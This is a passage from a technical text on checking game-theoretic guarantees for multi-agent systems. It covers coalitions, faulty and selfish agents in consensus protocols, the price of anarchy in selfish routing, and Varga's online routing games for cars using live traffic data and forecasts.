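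If a guarantee depends on agents that learn, the reviewer should ask for a proof that covers all coarse correlated equilibria. Some limits on total cost also hold for these agents. But a proof about long-run averages can't establish a safety property such as "no road is ever blocked", because a single blockage violates it.

Another good answer is a strict equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by changing its action. According to *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, these are the only equilibria that certain well-studied learning rules settle into from any nearby starting point. In the one-shot road game, the two equilibria without random choices are strict. Equilibria for temporal-logic goals usually aren't, because an agent that reaches its goal is indifferent between all the ways of reaching it.

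### Agents that act together

Agents that can make agreements may abandon a Nash equilibrium together. Suppose car A is waiting at a gate that B's owner controls, and car B is waiting at a gate that A's owner controls. Each owner wants only to get their own car through. If both gates stay shut, neither owner can do better by acting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the owners agree to open both gates, both cars get through.

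The shut gates are therefore not in the core, which excludes any outcome that some group could leave and make all its members better off, whatever the others do. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) observe that "whatever the others do" can be too strict a condition. Suppose A and B could both reach their goals by taking a shortcut together, and C could stop them only by parking across it, which would make C miss its own goal. Because C could do this, the standard definition rules out the deviation and keeps the original outcome in the core, even though A and B would probably take the shortcut in practice.

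The paper therefore also defines a version in which a deviation only has to succeed against credible responses, meaning those that leave the other agents no worse off than before. Some of the paper's checks need only polynomial memory, while the slowest take triply exponential time.

The core also doesn't account for groups that harm others without gaining anything, such as the indifferent gatekeeper who controls the gate in front of A. The outcome in which the gate opens and both cars pass is in the core because the gatekeeper gains nothing by closing the gate. But the gatekeeper also loses nothing by closing it, and so might do it anyway.

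Brice proposes strong secure equilibria for such cases. In a strong secure equilibrium, no group can make an outsider worse off without making at least one of its own members worse off. The open gate fails this test because the gatekeeper can harm A without becoming worse off.

His main example is a group of three people, Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine, who repeatedly exchange digital items without a trusted intermediary. Whoever sends an item first risks getting nothing back. If Adélaïde and Barthélémy trade through Capucine, she could help Adélaïde cheat Barthélémy. Under Brice's protocol, Barthélémy would then stop trading with both of them. Adélaïde may be content with what she took, but Capucine would have gained nothing and lost a trading partner. She therefore has no reason to help, and the protocol is safe as long as everyone values future trades.

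To check for such an equilibrium, Brice turns the problem into a game between a prover and a challenger. At each step, the prover proposes a move for the agent whose turn it is. The challenger either accepts the move or chooses another one, and choosing another adds that agent to a list of deviators. The challenger wins if some agent ends up worse off than promised while no deviator does. If nobody deviates, the challenger wins only if the run doesn't produce the promised result.

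There are exponentially many possible lists of deviators, but a list can only grow during a run. A program can therefore handle one list at a time, using only polynomial memory, if each agent's goal depends only on which states recur forever. If a separate automaton describes each goal, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

The same model can include agents that aren't rational. It represents a fully hostile agent as one that always reaches its goal, so nothing deters it, and a fully trusted agent as one that loses whenever anyone else does, so it never joins an attack.

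A reviewer should check which agents can coordinate. Cars from one maker may share a program and a data connection, and bidders in an auction may have the same owner. A proof that covers only individual deviations doesn't apply to what such agents can do together.

### Faulty agents among selfish ones

A group can contain both selfish agents and agents that behave arbitrarily because of a fault or an attack. Proofs about Nash equilibria don't cover such a group because they allow only for selfishness. The agreement protocol by Pease, Shostak and Lamport doesn't cover it either, since it allows only for faults.

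*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) uses definitions that cover both agents that deviate together and agents that behave arbitrarily. Strategies are k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can all gain by deviating together. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. Strategies are t-immune if no group of up to t agents can lower anyone else's payoff. Strategies are (k,t)-robust if no group of k selfish agents can all gain by deviating together, even with the help of up to t agents that behave arbitrarily.

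The Huntsman protocol achieves a form of this, apart from a small chance that someone breaks its cryptography. It lets a group agree on a value when messages may take unpredictably long and some members would profit from a disagreement. In a payment system, for example, a member could spend the same money twice if half the group recorded one payment and the other half recorded another. The protocol works if the number of members is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t), where k is the number of colluders and t is the number of faulty members. A group of ten can withstand four colluders alone, two colluders and two faulty members together, or three faulty members alone.

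Selfish members can defeat a protocol even when the only faults are crashes, in which a member stops sending messages. Suppose a group of five has to tolerate two crashes. Each member must then be able to decide after hearing from three members, including itself, because the other two may have crashed. A selfish member can tell two of the others that the value is "yes" and the remaining two that it is "no". If messages between the two pairs are slow, each member of a pair counts itself, its partner and the selfish member as agreeing, and decides. The two pairs then reach different decisions although nobody has crashed.

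Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove more generally that no protocol for agreement among n members is robust against k colluders and t crashes if k + 2t is at least n, unless it includes what they call a baiting strategy. This strategy rewards a colluder for betraying the others, so that the colluder gains more from betrayal than from the attack.

Another impossibility result involves just one crash and one selfish agent. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies groups that choose between 0 and 1, where each member prefers one of the two but would rather agree on the other than not agree at all. The procedure must be fair, meaning that if c of the n members work properly and want a value, that value wins with probability at least c/n. Messages arrive on time, so agreement itself is not a problem.

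Suppose only member i wants 1. If i never crashes, 1 must sometimes win. If i crashes before it sends anything, the others can't know what it wanted and always choose 0. Between these two cases is a series in which i crashes a little later each time and sends one more message than before. At some point in the series, one more message from i to some member j turns a certain 0 into a possible 1. But j wants 0, so it gains by pretending the message never arrived. Every protocol therefore has a pattern of crashes and preferences for which some member gains by cheating. The group still reaches agreement, but j has biased the result.

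An agent can exploit this only if it knows enough about the crashes and the others' preferences. Halpern and Vilaça show that if the crashes and preferences instead follow a probability distribution that meets certain conditions, there is a fair protocol in which no agent gains on average by deviating. It tolerates up to f crashes as long as f + 1 is less than n. The protocol relies on the threat that an agent that detects an inconsistency will make the whole agreement fail. Pretending to crash is therefore risky, since a few real crashes could expose the pretense.

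A proof of this kind should state k, t, the type of fault and what the agents know about each other's faults. If it covers selfish behaviour and faults only in separate theorems, it leaves open whether the guarantee holds when both occur together. The five-member example shows how a protocol can withstand two crashes and still fail because of one selfish member.

### Agents that want something else

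An equilibrium guarantee depends on the goals in the model. If those goals are wrong, the proof doesn't cover the real agents. In the one-shot narrow road example, suppose a driver hates giving way so much that passing second is worth −1 instead of 1. Going is then better for this driver whatever the other does, since it gives 2 instead of 0 if the other waits and 0 instead of −1 if the other goes. If both drivers are like this, the only equilibrium is for both to go, and they block the road. If only one is, the other waits and both get through.

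Models can also leave out incentives from outside the system. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019) surveys the use of game theory in the security of cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin is secure only if participants with most of the computing power follow its rules, and the system pays them to do so. Controlling half of the total computing power for an hour would have cost about $670,000 in May 2019. An attack may never be worthwhile in a model that includes only Bitcoin's own rewards, but it could be worthwhile for someone who expects to earn more than the cost of the attack by, for example, betting on a fall in Bitcoin's price.

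Some earlier work on agreement protocols assumed that all selfish members want to reach agreement. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli point out that this isn't true of members who can profit from a disagreement by spending the same money twice. A proof that relies on this assumption doesn't protect a payment system against them.

Sometimes the rules change what people want. Azouvi and Hicks cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which nurseries introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. A model with fixed goals predicts that fewer parents will be late, but more parents were late because they treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. When the nurseries dropped the fine, the parents' behaviour didn't return to what it had been.

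A reviewer should ask what evidence supports each assumed goal and how wrong the assumption could be before the result changes. In the narrow-road example, the equilibria without random choices stay the same as long as drivers prefer passing second to a blocked road, which is a fairly mild assumption about most drivers. A guarantee that depends on exact payoffs needs much better evidence.

If an agent's goals are unknown, the model can let it do anything and still assume that the others are rational. It also helps to prove each property separately, with only the assumptions it needs. For example, car A can keep the road clear by waiting until B is through, whatever B wants. The assumption that B wants to pass is needed only to prove that both cars get through. If that assumption is wrong, A may wait forever, but it won't cause a blockage.

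## Bounding what selfish choice can cost

When traffic is heavy, drivers who each pick their own fastest route rarely reach the lowest possible total travel time, so a guarantee that they will is usually false. But one can often prove a limit on how far they fall short. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium, here its total travel time, divided by the lowest cost that any joint plan could reach. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choice adds nothing to the total, and a ratio of 2 means that it can double the total. According to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001.

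### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou used two roads in 1920 to illustrate the problem. In the modern version, a wide road and a short road lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. There are so many drivers that a single one has no noticeable effect on the travel time.

The short road never takes more than an hour, so nobody gains by choosing the wide one. In equilibrium, everyone takes the short road and the trip takes 1 hour. If only a fraction x took it, the average time would be x · x + (1 − x) · 1. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

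Nobody would be worse off at the optimum, because half of the drivers would still need an hour and the others only half an hour. But a driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching to the short one. Each additional driver on the short road spends x hours there and adds another x hours of delay, spread over everyone else. Selfish drivers ignore the delay they cause others unless something, such as a toll, makes them pay for it.

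### Braess's extra road

In 1968 Dietrich Braess discovered that a new road can make everyone slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes when T cars use that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each driver needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

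Now someone builds a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so driving to B through A is always faster than driving there directly. Likewise, driving from A to End through B is always faster than taking the direct road. Everyone therefore takes Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a Heidelberg University web page, shows that this is an equilibrium, since a single driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

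To minimize average travel time, a central controller would send only 500 cars across the new road. The average would then be 64.7 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1.24. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs only where users act independently and without cooperating. Something similar seems to have happened in Stuttgart, where investments in the road network in 1969 brought no improvement until the city closed a section of new road.

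### The 4/3 theorem

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network where the travel time on each road is linear in its traffic x, meaning it equals ax + b with a and b nonnegative. The bound holds for any network size, layout, and number of different trips. Central control can therefore save at most a quarter of the total travel time.

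The proof uses the marginal cost of a road, which is the total time that one more driver adds. It equals 2ax + b, made up of the driver's own time, ax + b, and the delay to others, ax. In equilibrium, all the routes that drivers use for a given trip have the same travel time, and no other route is faster. At the optimum, the same is true of marginal cost. The rest takes three steps:

1. Halve the equilibrium traffic on every road. The marginal cost of each road is now 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which was its travel time in equilibrium. The halved traffic therefore meets the condition for an optimum and is the best plan for half the drivers.
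2. This plan costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, since there are half as many drivers and each needs at least half as long.
3. Now add the other half of the drivers in any way. Each adds at least the current marginal cost of their trip, which is the equilibrium travel time. Together they add at least half of the equilibrium total.

Under any plan for all the drivers, the total travel time is therefore at least 3/4 of the equilibrium total. In Pigou's example, if half the drivers take the short road, their travel times add up to 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the other half add at least 1/2, for a total of at least 3/4.

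In this model, an equilibrium always exists and all equilibria have the same total cost, which rules out two of the ways equilibrium guarantees can fail. A reviewer also only has to check that the travel times are linear, rather than search for equilibria as rational verification tools do.

Finding the roads that slow everyone down is much harder. Roughgarden and Tardos report that, with linear travel times, keeping every road open gives an equilibrium travel time at most 4/3 of what the best set of closures could achieve. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

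Real drivers don't measure travel times exactly, and many will accept a slightly slower route. Suppose each driver's route takes at most a fraction ε longer than the fastest one. The limit then rises from 4/3 to 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε), which is 1.35 for a tolerance of 1%. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) compares such traffic with an exact equilibrium. With linear travel times and a small ε, total travel time can differ by a fraction of about √ε in either direction, so a tolerance of 1% can change it by about 10%.

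One example joins ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. In each stretch, a different tenth of the drivers takes the wide road. Every driver's route is then about 1% slower than the fastest one available, but everyone's trip takes 9% less time than in equilibrium. A navigation app could use drivers' tolerance for slightly slower routes to reduce congestion, but the same tolerance can also make traffic worse.

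### Steeper costs

Traffic on many roads slows only a little until the road is nearly full, and then slows a lot. Suppose Pigou's short road takes xᵖ hours instead of x. In equilibrium everyone still uses it and spends an hour travelling, but the average travel time under the best plan falls as p grows.

| Time on the short road | Equilibrium average | Best possible average | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
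| x hours | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| x² hours | 60 minutes | 36.9 minutes | 1.63 |
| x⁴ hours | 60 minutes | 27.9 minutes | 2.15 |
| x¹⁰ hours | 60 minutes | 17.1 minutes | 3.51 |
| x¹⁰⁰ hours | 60 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 18.3 |

For p = 10, the best plan puts 79% of the drivers on the short road, where the trip takes about five and a half minutes, while the other 21% spend an hour on the wide road. As p increases, the price of anarchy grows without limit, roughly like p/ln p. So no single bound covers all cost functions, even for a network of two roads.

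*The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) proved that for almost any class of cost functions, the worst case already occurs with parallel roads between two places. The limits in the table therefore also hold for larger networks whose travel times are polynomials of the same degree with no negative coefficients. The US Bureau of Public Roads formula that traffic engineers often use has degree 4, so its limit is 2.15.

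Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, however steeply travel times rise with traffic, the total travel time in equilibrium is never higher than that of the best plan for twice as much traffic. If no road could be faster than it is in equilibrium, any plan for twice as many drivers would take at least twice the equilibrium total. Imposing that limit on speed adds at most one equilibrium total to any plan's travel time, so without the limit the plan still takes at least the equilibrium total.

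### When each driver counts

These results treat traffic as a fluid. With few drivers, each one noticeably slows the roads they use, and the losses can be larger. One example has three places, U, V and W. The roads U→V, U→W, V→W and W→V each take as many minutes as there are cars on them. The roads V→U and W→U take no time.

| Driver | Trip | Time if all drive directly | Detour | Time if all take their detours |
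|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U to V | 1 | through W | 3 |
| 2 | U to W | 1 | through V | 3 |
| 3 | V to W | 1 | through U | 2 |
| 4 | W to V | 1 | through U | 2 |

If everyone takes their detour, a driver who switches alone to the direct road takes exactly as long as before, so this is an equilibrium. The drivers' travel times total 10 minutes, compared with 4 if everyone takes the direct route. The ratio is 5/2, and two teams independently proved in 2005 that no network with linear travel times has a higher one. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) gives this limit as 2.618 when some drivers add more traffic than others.

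The bad equilibrium in this example is fragile. If driver 1 switches to the direct road, which adds no time to the trip, driver 2 can save two minutes by switching too. Drivers 3 and 4 then gain by switching, and everyone ends up driving directly. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that the equilibria without random choices that make these bounds tight are generally unstable in this way, so natural learning rules almost never lead to them. They conclude that researchers should rely less on worst-case equilibria. The limit of 5/2 still holds, but it probably overstates the delay that selfish choice causes when drivers learn.

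Steeper delay functions raise the worst ratio more here than in the fluid model. For polynomials of degree d, it grows at least as fast as d to the power d/2, instead of d/ln d. The comparison with twice as much traffic also fails. For any number n, Roughgarden and Tardos construct a network in which two selfish drivers take far longer in total than n coordinated drivers.

There may be no limit if the optimum has zero cost. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) studies a model close to the narrow road, in which agents incur a cost only when they meet others head-on. An equilibrium always exists, and the best plan is one, but the price of anarchy is unbounded. Suppose two corridors connect two rooms, and two robots want to cross in each direction. If each corridor has one robot going each way, every robot meets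 one other, and no robot can avoid this by switching corridors alone. If the robots used one corridor for each direction, none would meet, and a rule requiring this would remove the bad equilibrium.

### Agents that never reach equilibrium

In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) showed that many of these bounds also hold for learning agents that never settle into an equilibrium. Let s be what the agents actually do and s* the best plan. Imagine that each agent in turn switches alone to its part of s* while the others stick to s, and add up what these agents would pay. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*, this sum is at most

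λ · (total cost of s*) + μ · (total cost of s),

where μ is less than 1. If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by its switch, so the total cost of s is at most the sum. Combining the two inequalities and rearranging shows that s costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times as much as s*.

For individual drivers and linear travel times, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work, which gives 5/2 again. Suppose a road's travel time equals the number of cars on it, and y drivers use it under the best plan while z use it now. Their total travel time on the road is y² under the best plan and z² now. Each of the y drivers would find at most z + 1 cars there after switching alone to the best plan, so their times after such switches add up to at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers, this is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². In the four-driver example, the drivers' times after switching alone add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, and the limit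 is (5/3) · 4 + (1/3) · 10, which is also 10.

This argument uses the equilibrium only to show that no agent gains by switching to its part of the best plan. By definition, agents without regret meet the same condition on average in the long run. If the inequality holds every day, it also holds on average over many days. The average total cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks towards zero. This bound holds for any no-regret learning method, even if the traffic never settles.

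Roughgarden also proved that this method gives the best possible bound for congestion games, in which costs depend only on how many agents use each road or other resource. Across all such games with a given class of cost functions, the worst ratio is the same for equilibria as for agents without regret. In other games the method can be too pessimistic. For the one-shot narrow road, the version for payoffs guarantees only 1/4 of the highest total payoff, but cars without regret get at least 4/9 of it because they fail at most 5/9 of the time. The method gives no finite bound for some games in which agents build a network together, because one agent changing its choice might disconnect the network and make the cost infinite.

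Agents that react too strongly may have regret forever. Suppose two identical roads each take x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them, and every driver takes whichever road was empty the day before. All drivers then switch roads together each day, and the trip always takes an hour. It would take half an hour if they split evenly, so their travel time is twice the optimum, although the price of anarchy in this network is 1. The bound doesn't apply because the drivers have regret. A driver who always stayed on one road would need an hour every second day and almost no time on the others.

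If the roads take xᵖ hours, the ratio is 2ᵖ, or 16 for p = 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that common learning rules can produce this average travel time, or chaotic traffic, if drivers respond strongly to the delays they experience. The usual convergence proofs rule this out by assuming that drivers adjust very little, and less as traffic grows. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that regret vanishes when agents adjust as fast as they do in practice, especially when cars choose routes from live data.

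### What the theorems assume

All these models fix the number of drivers. In Pigou's example, the price of anarchy is 4/3 when the traffic just fills the short road. With half as many drivers it is 1, because everyone takes the short road, which is also the best plan. With twice as many it is 8/7. A bound that holds for every amount of traffic covers all these cases, but not changes in the amount. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the total number of cars crossing the river there fell over the next two years. Similarly, a faster route may attract trips that people would not otherwise have made, and a comparison with fixed traffic can't show whether the extra trips are good or bad.

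The theorems also depend on the form of the costs. Piliouras and colleagues show that the ratio has no upper limit, even with linear costs and two drivers, if the constant b may be negative while all actual costs stay positive. Suppose two drivers choose at random between two roads, each of which costs as much as the number of cars on it. Their average cost is 1.5 each, compared with 1 if they use different roads, so the ratio is 1.5. Subtracting 0.99 from the cost of each road lowers these figures to 0.51 and 0.01, which raises the ratio to 51. Each driver still loses 0.5 and has the same incentives as before. A study that counts only delays can therefore report a much higher ratio than one that counts whole trips, so a reviewer should ask for the absolute loss as well.

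These games don't model the passage of time, so a car slows every road on its route at once, including roads it would not reach for another hour. Roughgarden and Tardos interpret the equilibrium as a steady state, which daily commuters at rush hour are most likely to reach. The bounds don't cover queues that form while drivers are already on their way.

Finally, the theorems limit the drivers' total travel time, not any one driver's. In Braess's network, the plan with the lowest total takes 45 minutes for the 500 drivers on the new road and 67.5 minutes for everyone else, although they all make the same trip. In equilibrium, they would all need 80 minutes. *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) studies this conflict between fairness to individual drivers and low total travel time. With linear travel times, one driver's trip can take up to three times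 as long as another's between the same places under the plan with the lowest total. In the best equilibrium, this factor is at most 2, and the total is at most twice the optimum. For travel times of degree d, the factors are 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 for the lowest-total plan and 2ᵈ for the best equilibrium, whose total is at most d + 1 times the optimum. Tests on New York's road network gave much better results than these worst cases.

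Piliouras and colleagues show that a bound on the total can hold even when every agent does worse than it could have guaranteed itself by ignoring what the others want.

Protecting the driver with the longest travel time requires a different ratio, the longest travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest maximum travel time that any plan could achieve. According to *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two*, this ratio can reach n − 1 in a network of n places, even if all drivers have the same start and destination and traffic behaves like a fluid. If drivers make different trips, it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For individual drivers on a ring of roads whose travel times grow linearly with traffic, it is at most 2.

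## Checking agents that react to live data: cars choosing routes

The limits on how much selfish routing can increase travel time assume steady traffic and drivers who know how long every route takes. Cars that navigate by live data don't fit these assumptions. They enter the road network one after another, and each chooses its route using reports of road speeds from some minutes earlier. By the time a car reaches a road, the traffic there may have changed, partly because other cars acted on the same reports.

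Varga models such cars with what he calls the online routing game. His theorems about this game are the main support for the 2017 claim that nobody can guarantee good traffic from cars that don't cooperate.

### The online routing game

Varga (2015), in *Paradox Phenomena in Autonomously Self-Adapting Navigation*, defines the game by six components:

- t, a sequence of equal time steps
- T, the number of time steps in one time unit
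- G, the road network, in which several parallel roads may connect the same two places
- c, which gives the travel time on each road for a given inflow of cars
- r, the streams of traffic, each with a start, a destination and a density
- k, the route decisions of the cars as they enter

If a time unit has six steps and a car enters every second step, the density of the stream is 3.

A car picks its whole route when it enters the network. The travel time on each road has a fixed part, which applies even without congestion, and a variable part that grows with the inflow. Cars can't overtake on a road, and they keep a minimum gap. They know the fixed part of the travel time, but learn the variable part only when a car leaves the road and reports how long it took. Between reports, the other cars take the last reported value and subtract the time since that report.

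In the basic version of the game, each car takes the route that is currently fastest according to these reports. Varga chose this rule because typical navigation software works similarly.

To measure whether live data helps, he divides the travel time of cars that use it by the travel time of cars that choose their routes from the fixed part alone, as if there were no traffic. He calls this ratio the "benefit of online real-time data", although a value above 1 means that trips take longer with live data. Since the traffic may never settle, the ratio has a worst-case, an average and a best-case version. The worst case uses the longest travel time that occurs.

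This standard is easy to meet, because cars without live data all take the same route however slow it gets. The price of anarchy is a stricter standard, because it compares traffic with the best possible plan.

### Cars that follow the latest reports

Varga proved three theorems about cars that take the currently fastest route. In the lecture slides *Models of the Collective Behaviour of Autonomous Cars* (Varga, 2018), each of them begins with "There are", so each states that at least one network with a certain problem exists:

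- In some games there is no equilibrium at certain traffic levels, and the traffic fluctuates without settling.
- In some games with a single stream, the traffic on some road is at times denser than the stream that entered the network. Varga calls this "single flow intensification".
- In some games the worst-case benefit is above 1, so some drivers are worse off than they would be without live data.

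The first theorem uses a network of two parallel roads. Each road is slower when it carries all the traffic than the other is when uncongested, so whichever road the cars choose soon appears to be the slower one.

The other two theorems share a network in which cars take either a main road or a side road to a junction, then all take the same last road. In an example that meets Varga's conditions, one car enters per minute. The main road takes 8 minutes without congestion and 12 minutes when every car uses it, while the side road always takes 10. The last road normally takes 5 minutes. Without live data, everyone chooses the main road because 8 is less than 10, and the trip takes 12 + 5 = 17 minutes.

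Now suppose that the cars have live data and that the first report of 12 minutes on the main road arrives at minute 20. From then on, cars choose the side road, and they catch up with the cars that entered just before them:

| Enters at minute | Road | Minutes to the junction | Reaches the junction at minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | main | 12 | 30 |
| 19 | main | 12 | 31 |
| 20 | side | 10 | 30 |
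| 21 | side | 10 | 31 |

For two minutes, cars enter the last road at twice the rate at which they entered the network. If this slows the last road to 6 minutes, the trip takes 18 minutes for the car that entered at minute 19, one minute longer than without live data. The worst-case benefit is then at least 18/17, or about 1.06.

The traffic in this example also keeps fluctuating. Cars leaving the main road go on reporting 12 minutes until minute 31, although no car has entered it since minute 19. The other cars then count down from the last report, and their estimate falls below 10 minutes at minute 34. The whole stream then returns to the main road and congests it, and the cycle starts again. If the main road slows gradually as traffic grows, there is a steady split at which both roads take 10 minutes, but cars that follow this rule don't reach it.

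Varga compares this with Braess's paradox, because the trouble starts only when someone adds the side road. He advises road designers to avoid such parallel roads if cars navigate by live data. This advice seems too strong, since the theorem shows only that some drivers sometimes lose. In the example, most drivers gain from the side road, because a trip that uses it usually takes only 15 minutes.

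### Cars that report their routes in advance

If outdated reports cause the problem, forecasts might solve it. Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh, in *Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a system in which each vehicle sends out small software agents to explore possible routes and then to announce the one it has chosen. *Intention-Aware Routing of Electric Vehicles* (2015) applies the same idea to charging stations, predicting queues from other vehicles' current plans.

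In Varga's version, a central service stores the route of every car on the road and uses these routes to forecast traffic. The service provides only forecasts, so each new car chooses its own route. It takes the one with the shortest forecast travel time and reports its choice to the service.

All three problems can still occur. For example, bunching happens on two parallel roads with travel times of 10 + x and 10.5 + x, where x is the density of the traffic entering the road. Suppose one car enters per time unit. A car on the first road takes 11 time units. The next car uses the second road, takes only 10.5, and arrives half a time unit after the first instead of a full unit.

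The other two problems arise because the service's data can't include decisions that other cars are making at the same moment. Varga shows this with two streams of cars, each of density 1, that start at different places and reach a common junction by separate access roads, each taking 1 time unit. From there, two parallel roads lead to the destination. The first takes 10 + x and the second 10.5 + 10x.

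Without live data, both streams use the first road, which then takes 12. Including the access roads, each stream takes 13, for a total of 26. With forecasts, the cars see that the first road takes 12 and the empty second road only 10.5. Both streams switch at the same step, because neither knows the other is about to switch. With both streams on it, the second road takes 10.5 + 20 = 30.5.

In a better split, both roads take equally long, so no driver would gain by switching. If y is the density on the second road, this happens when 10 + (2 − y) = 10.5 + 10y, which gives y ≈ 0.14 and a travel time of about 11.86 on each road.

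This arithmetic treats traffic as a steady flow. In the game, a stream of density 1 is a single car per time unit, so the even split would mean sending about one car in 15 along the second road. The figure of 30.5 also applies only after both streams have used the second road for a full time unit. In the 2018 slides, Varga counts the cars that entered a road during the preceding time unit, and if two cars arrive together, one must wait for the minimum gap. Under this rule, the first car to switch needs 10.5 because the second road is empty, and the car just behind it needs slightly more than 20.5. Together they need about 31, compared with 24 if both had stayed on the first road.

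If the two cars decided one after the other, the second car's forecast would include the first car's choice. The forecast travel time on the second road would be 20.5, so the second car would stay on the first road, where it would need 12. Their combined travel time would be 22.5, less than without live data.

How much drivers can lose depends on the network. If the second road took 10.5 + 1,000x, it would still look attractive when empty but would take 2,010.5 with both streams on it. So no single limit on the loss covers all networks, even when every car reports its route truthfully.

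### The network with a guarantee

Varga did prove a guarantee for one version of Braess's network with a single stream. The network has two bottlenecks, each of which takes 1 + x/10. Each of the two outer routes combines one bottleneck with a road that always takes 15. The middle route uses both bottlenecks and a connecting road that takes 7.5. The minimum gap between cars is 0.1 time units.

Without traffic, the middle route takes 9.5 and the outer routes take 16. Cars without live data therefore all use the middle route and take 9.5 + r/5, where r is the density of the stream. Cars with forecasts do the same below a density of 65, so the ratio is exactly 1. From 65 upwards, they take at most 9.6 + r/5 on the middle route and at most 16.1 + r/10 on an outer one. At a density of 65, both limits are 22.6, compared with 22.5 without live data, so the ratio is 1 + 1/225. The ratio is lower for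 heavier traffic, so live data can never lengthen a driver's trip in this network by more than about 0.4%.

Varga also proved that after some time, travel times exceed those of the ordinary equilibrium by at most 0.1. At a density of 200, cars with forecasts eventually need about 26 time units, compared with 49.5 without live data. At a density of 100, each car needs 22.5 time units at equilibrium, but would need only 21 if the cars avoided the middle route and split evenly between the outer ones. The forecasts lead the cars to this equilibrium, including the inefficiency that Braess described.

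The proof works because the cars enter one at a time, so each forecast accounts for every car ahead. This led Varga to conjecture that if something prevents simultaneous decisions, forecasts will also limit fluctuations in larger networks, and the traffic will converge to the equilibrium. The 2018 slides add a second conjecture, that the benefit of live data can then be guaranteed.

The slides report a simulation of a real-world road scenario with two forecasting methods. The detailed method predicts the state of each road at the time the car would reach it, while the simple method uses the latest prediction available for each road. Both reduced fluctuations and gave better travel times than live data without forecasts. However, average travel times stayed above the equilibrium, so the simulation only partly supports convergence. Surprisingly, the simple method did better in heavy traffic,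 which suggests that more precise forecasts don't necessarily improve traffic.

*Dynamic Global Behaviour of Online Routing Games* (Varga, 2019) reported that it was still unknown whether these games converge to the equilibrium. By 2022, nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture about larger networks.

*Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025), a later paper, gives some reason for caution. It examines drivers who repeatedly switch to the best available route. In ordinary congested traffic, they can cycle forever unless they switch one at a time and each takes into account how their own car affects travel times. Taking turns is not enough by itself, because even a lone driver who ignores their own car's effect would switch forever between two identical roads, always seeing some delay on the one they are using and none on the empty one. This suggests that a proof of Varga's conjecture would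 also have to specify how a forecast accounts for the car requesting it, though it doesn't refute the conjecture, because Varga's cars choose only once.

Any guarantee based on forecasts also assumes that the cars report their routes honestly. A selfish car might gain by reporting false plans, for instance to make its preferred road look busy. Varga suggests that carmakers should certify that their software reports truthfully and that nobody can modify it. The guarantee then covers cars that choose routes selfishly but report them honestly.

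### What other models show

Fluctuations also appear in a much more detailed traffic model. Davis (2009), in *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information*, simulated a two-lane highway where a stalled vehicle blocks one lane and drivers can take a slower bypass. When drivers chose routes by the latest travel times, strong oscillations developed in every case where congestion made them use the bypass. Each cycle took about 1,000 seconds, much longer than the delay in the information, because the jam near the stalled vehicle took time to clear.

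Davis then replaced the latest travel times with predictions based on the number of vehicles on the highway. The system learned how this number related to the travel times that drivers later experienced. Traffic settled close to an equilibrium without drivers reporting their plans. It could not reach an exact equilibrium because the highway's travel time jumped when the inflow rose from 455 to 460 vehicles per hour per lane. The two routes would have taken equally long only if the highway had stayed in a state between free flow and congestion, and that state was unstable. Varga's model leaves out this obstacle because it assumes that travel times change continuously with traffic.

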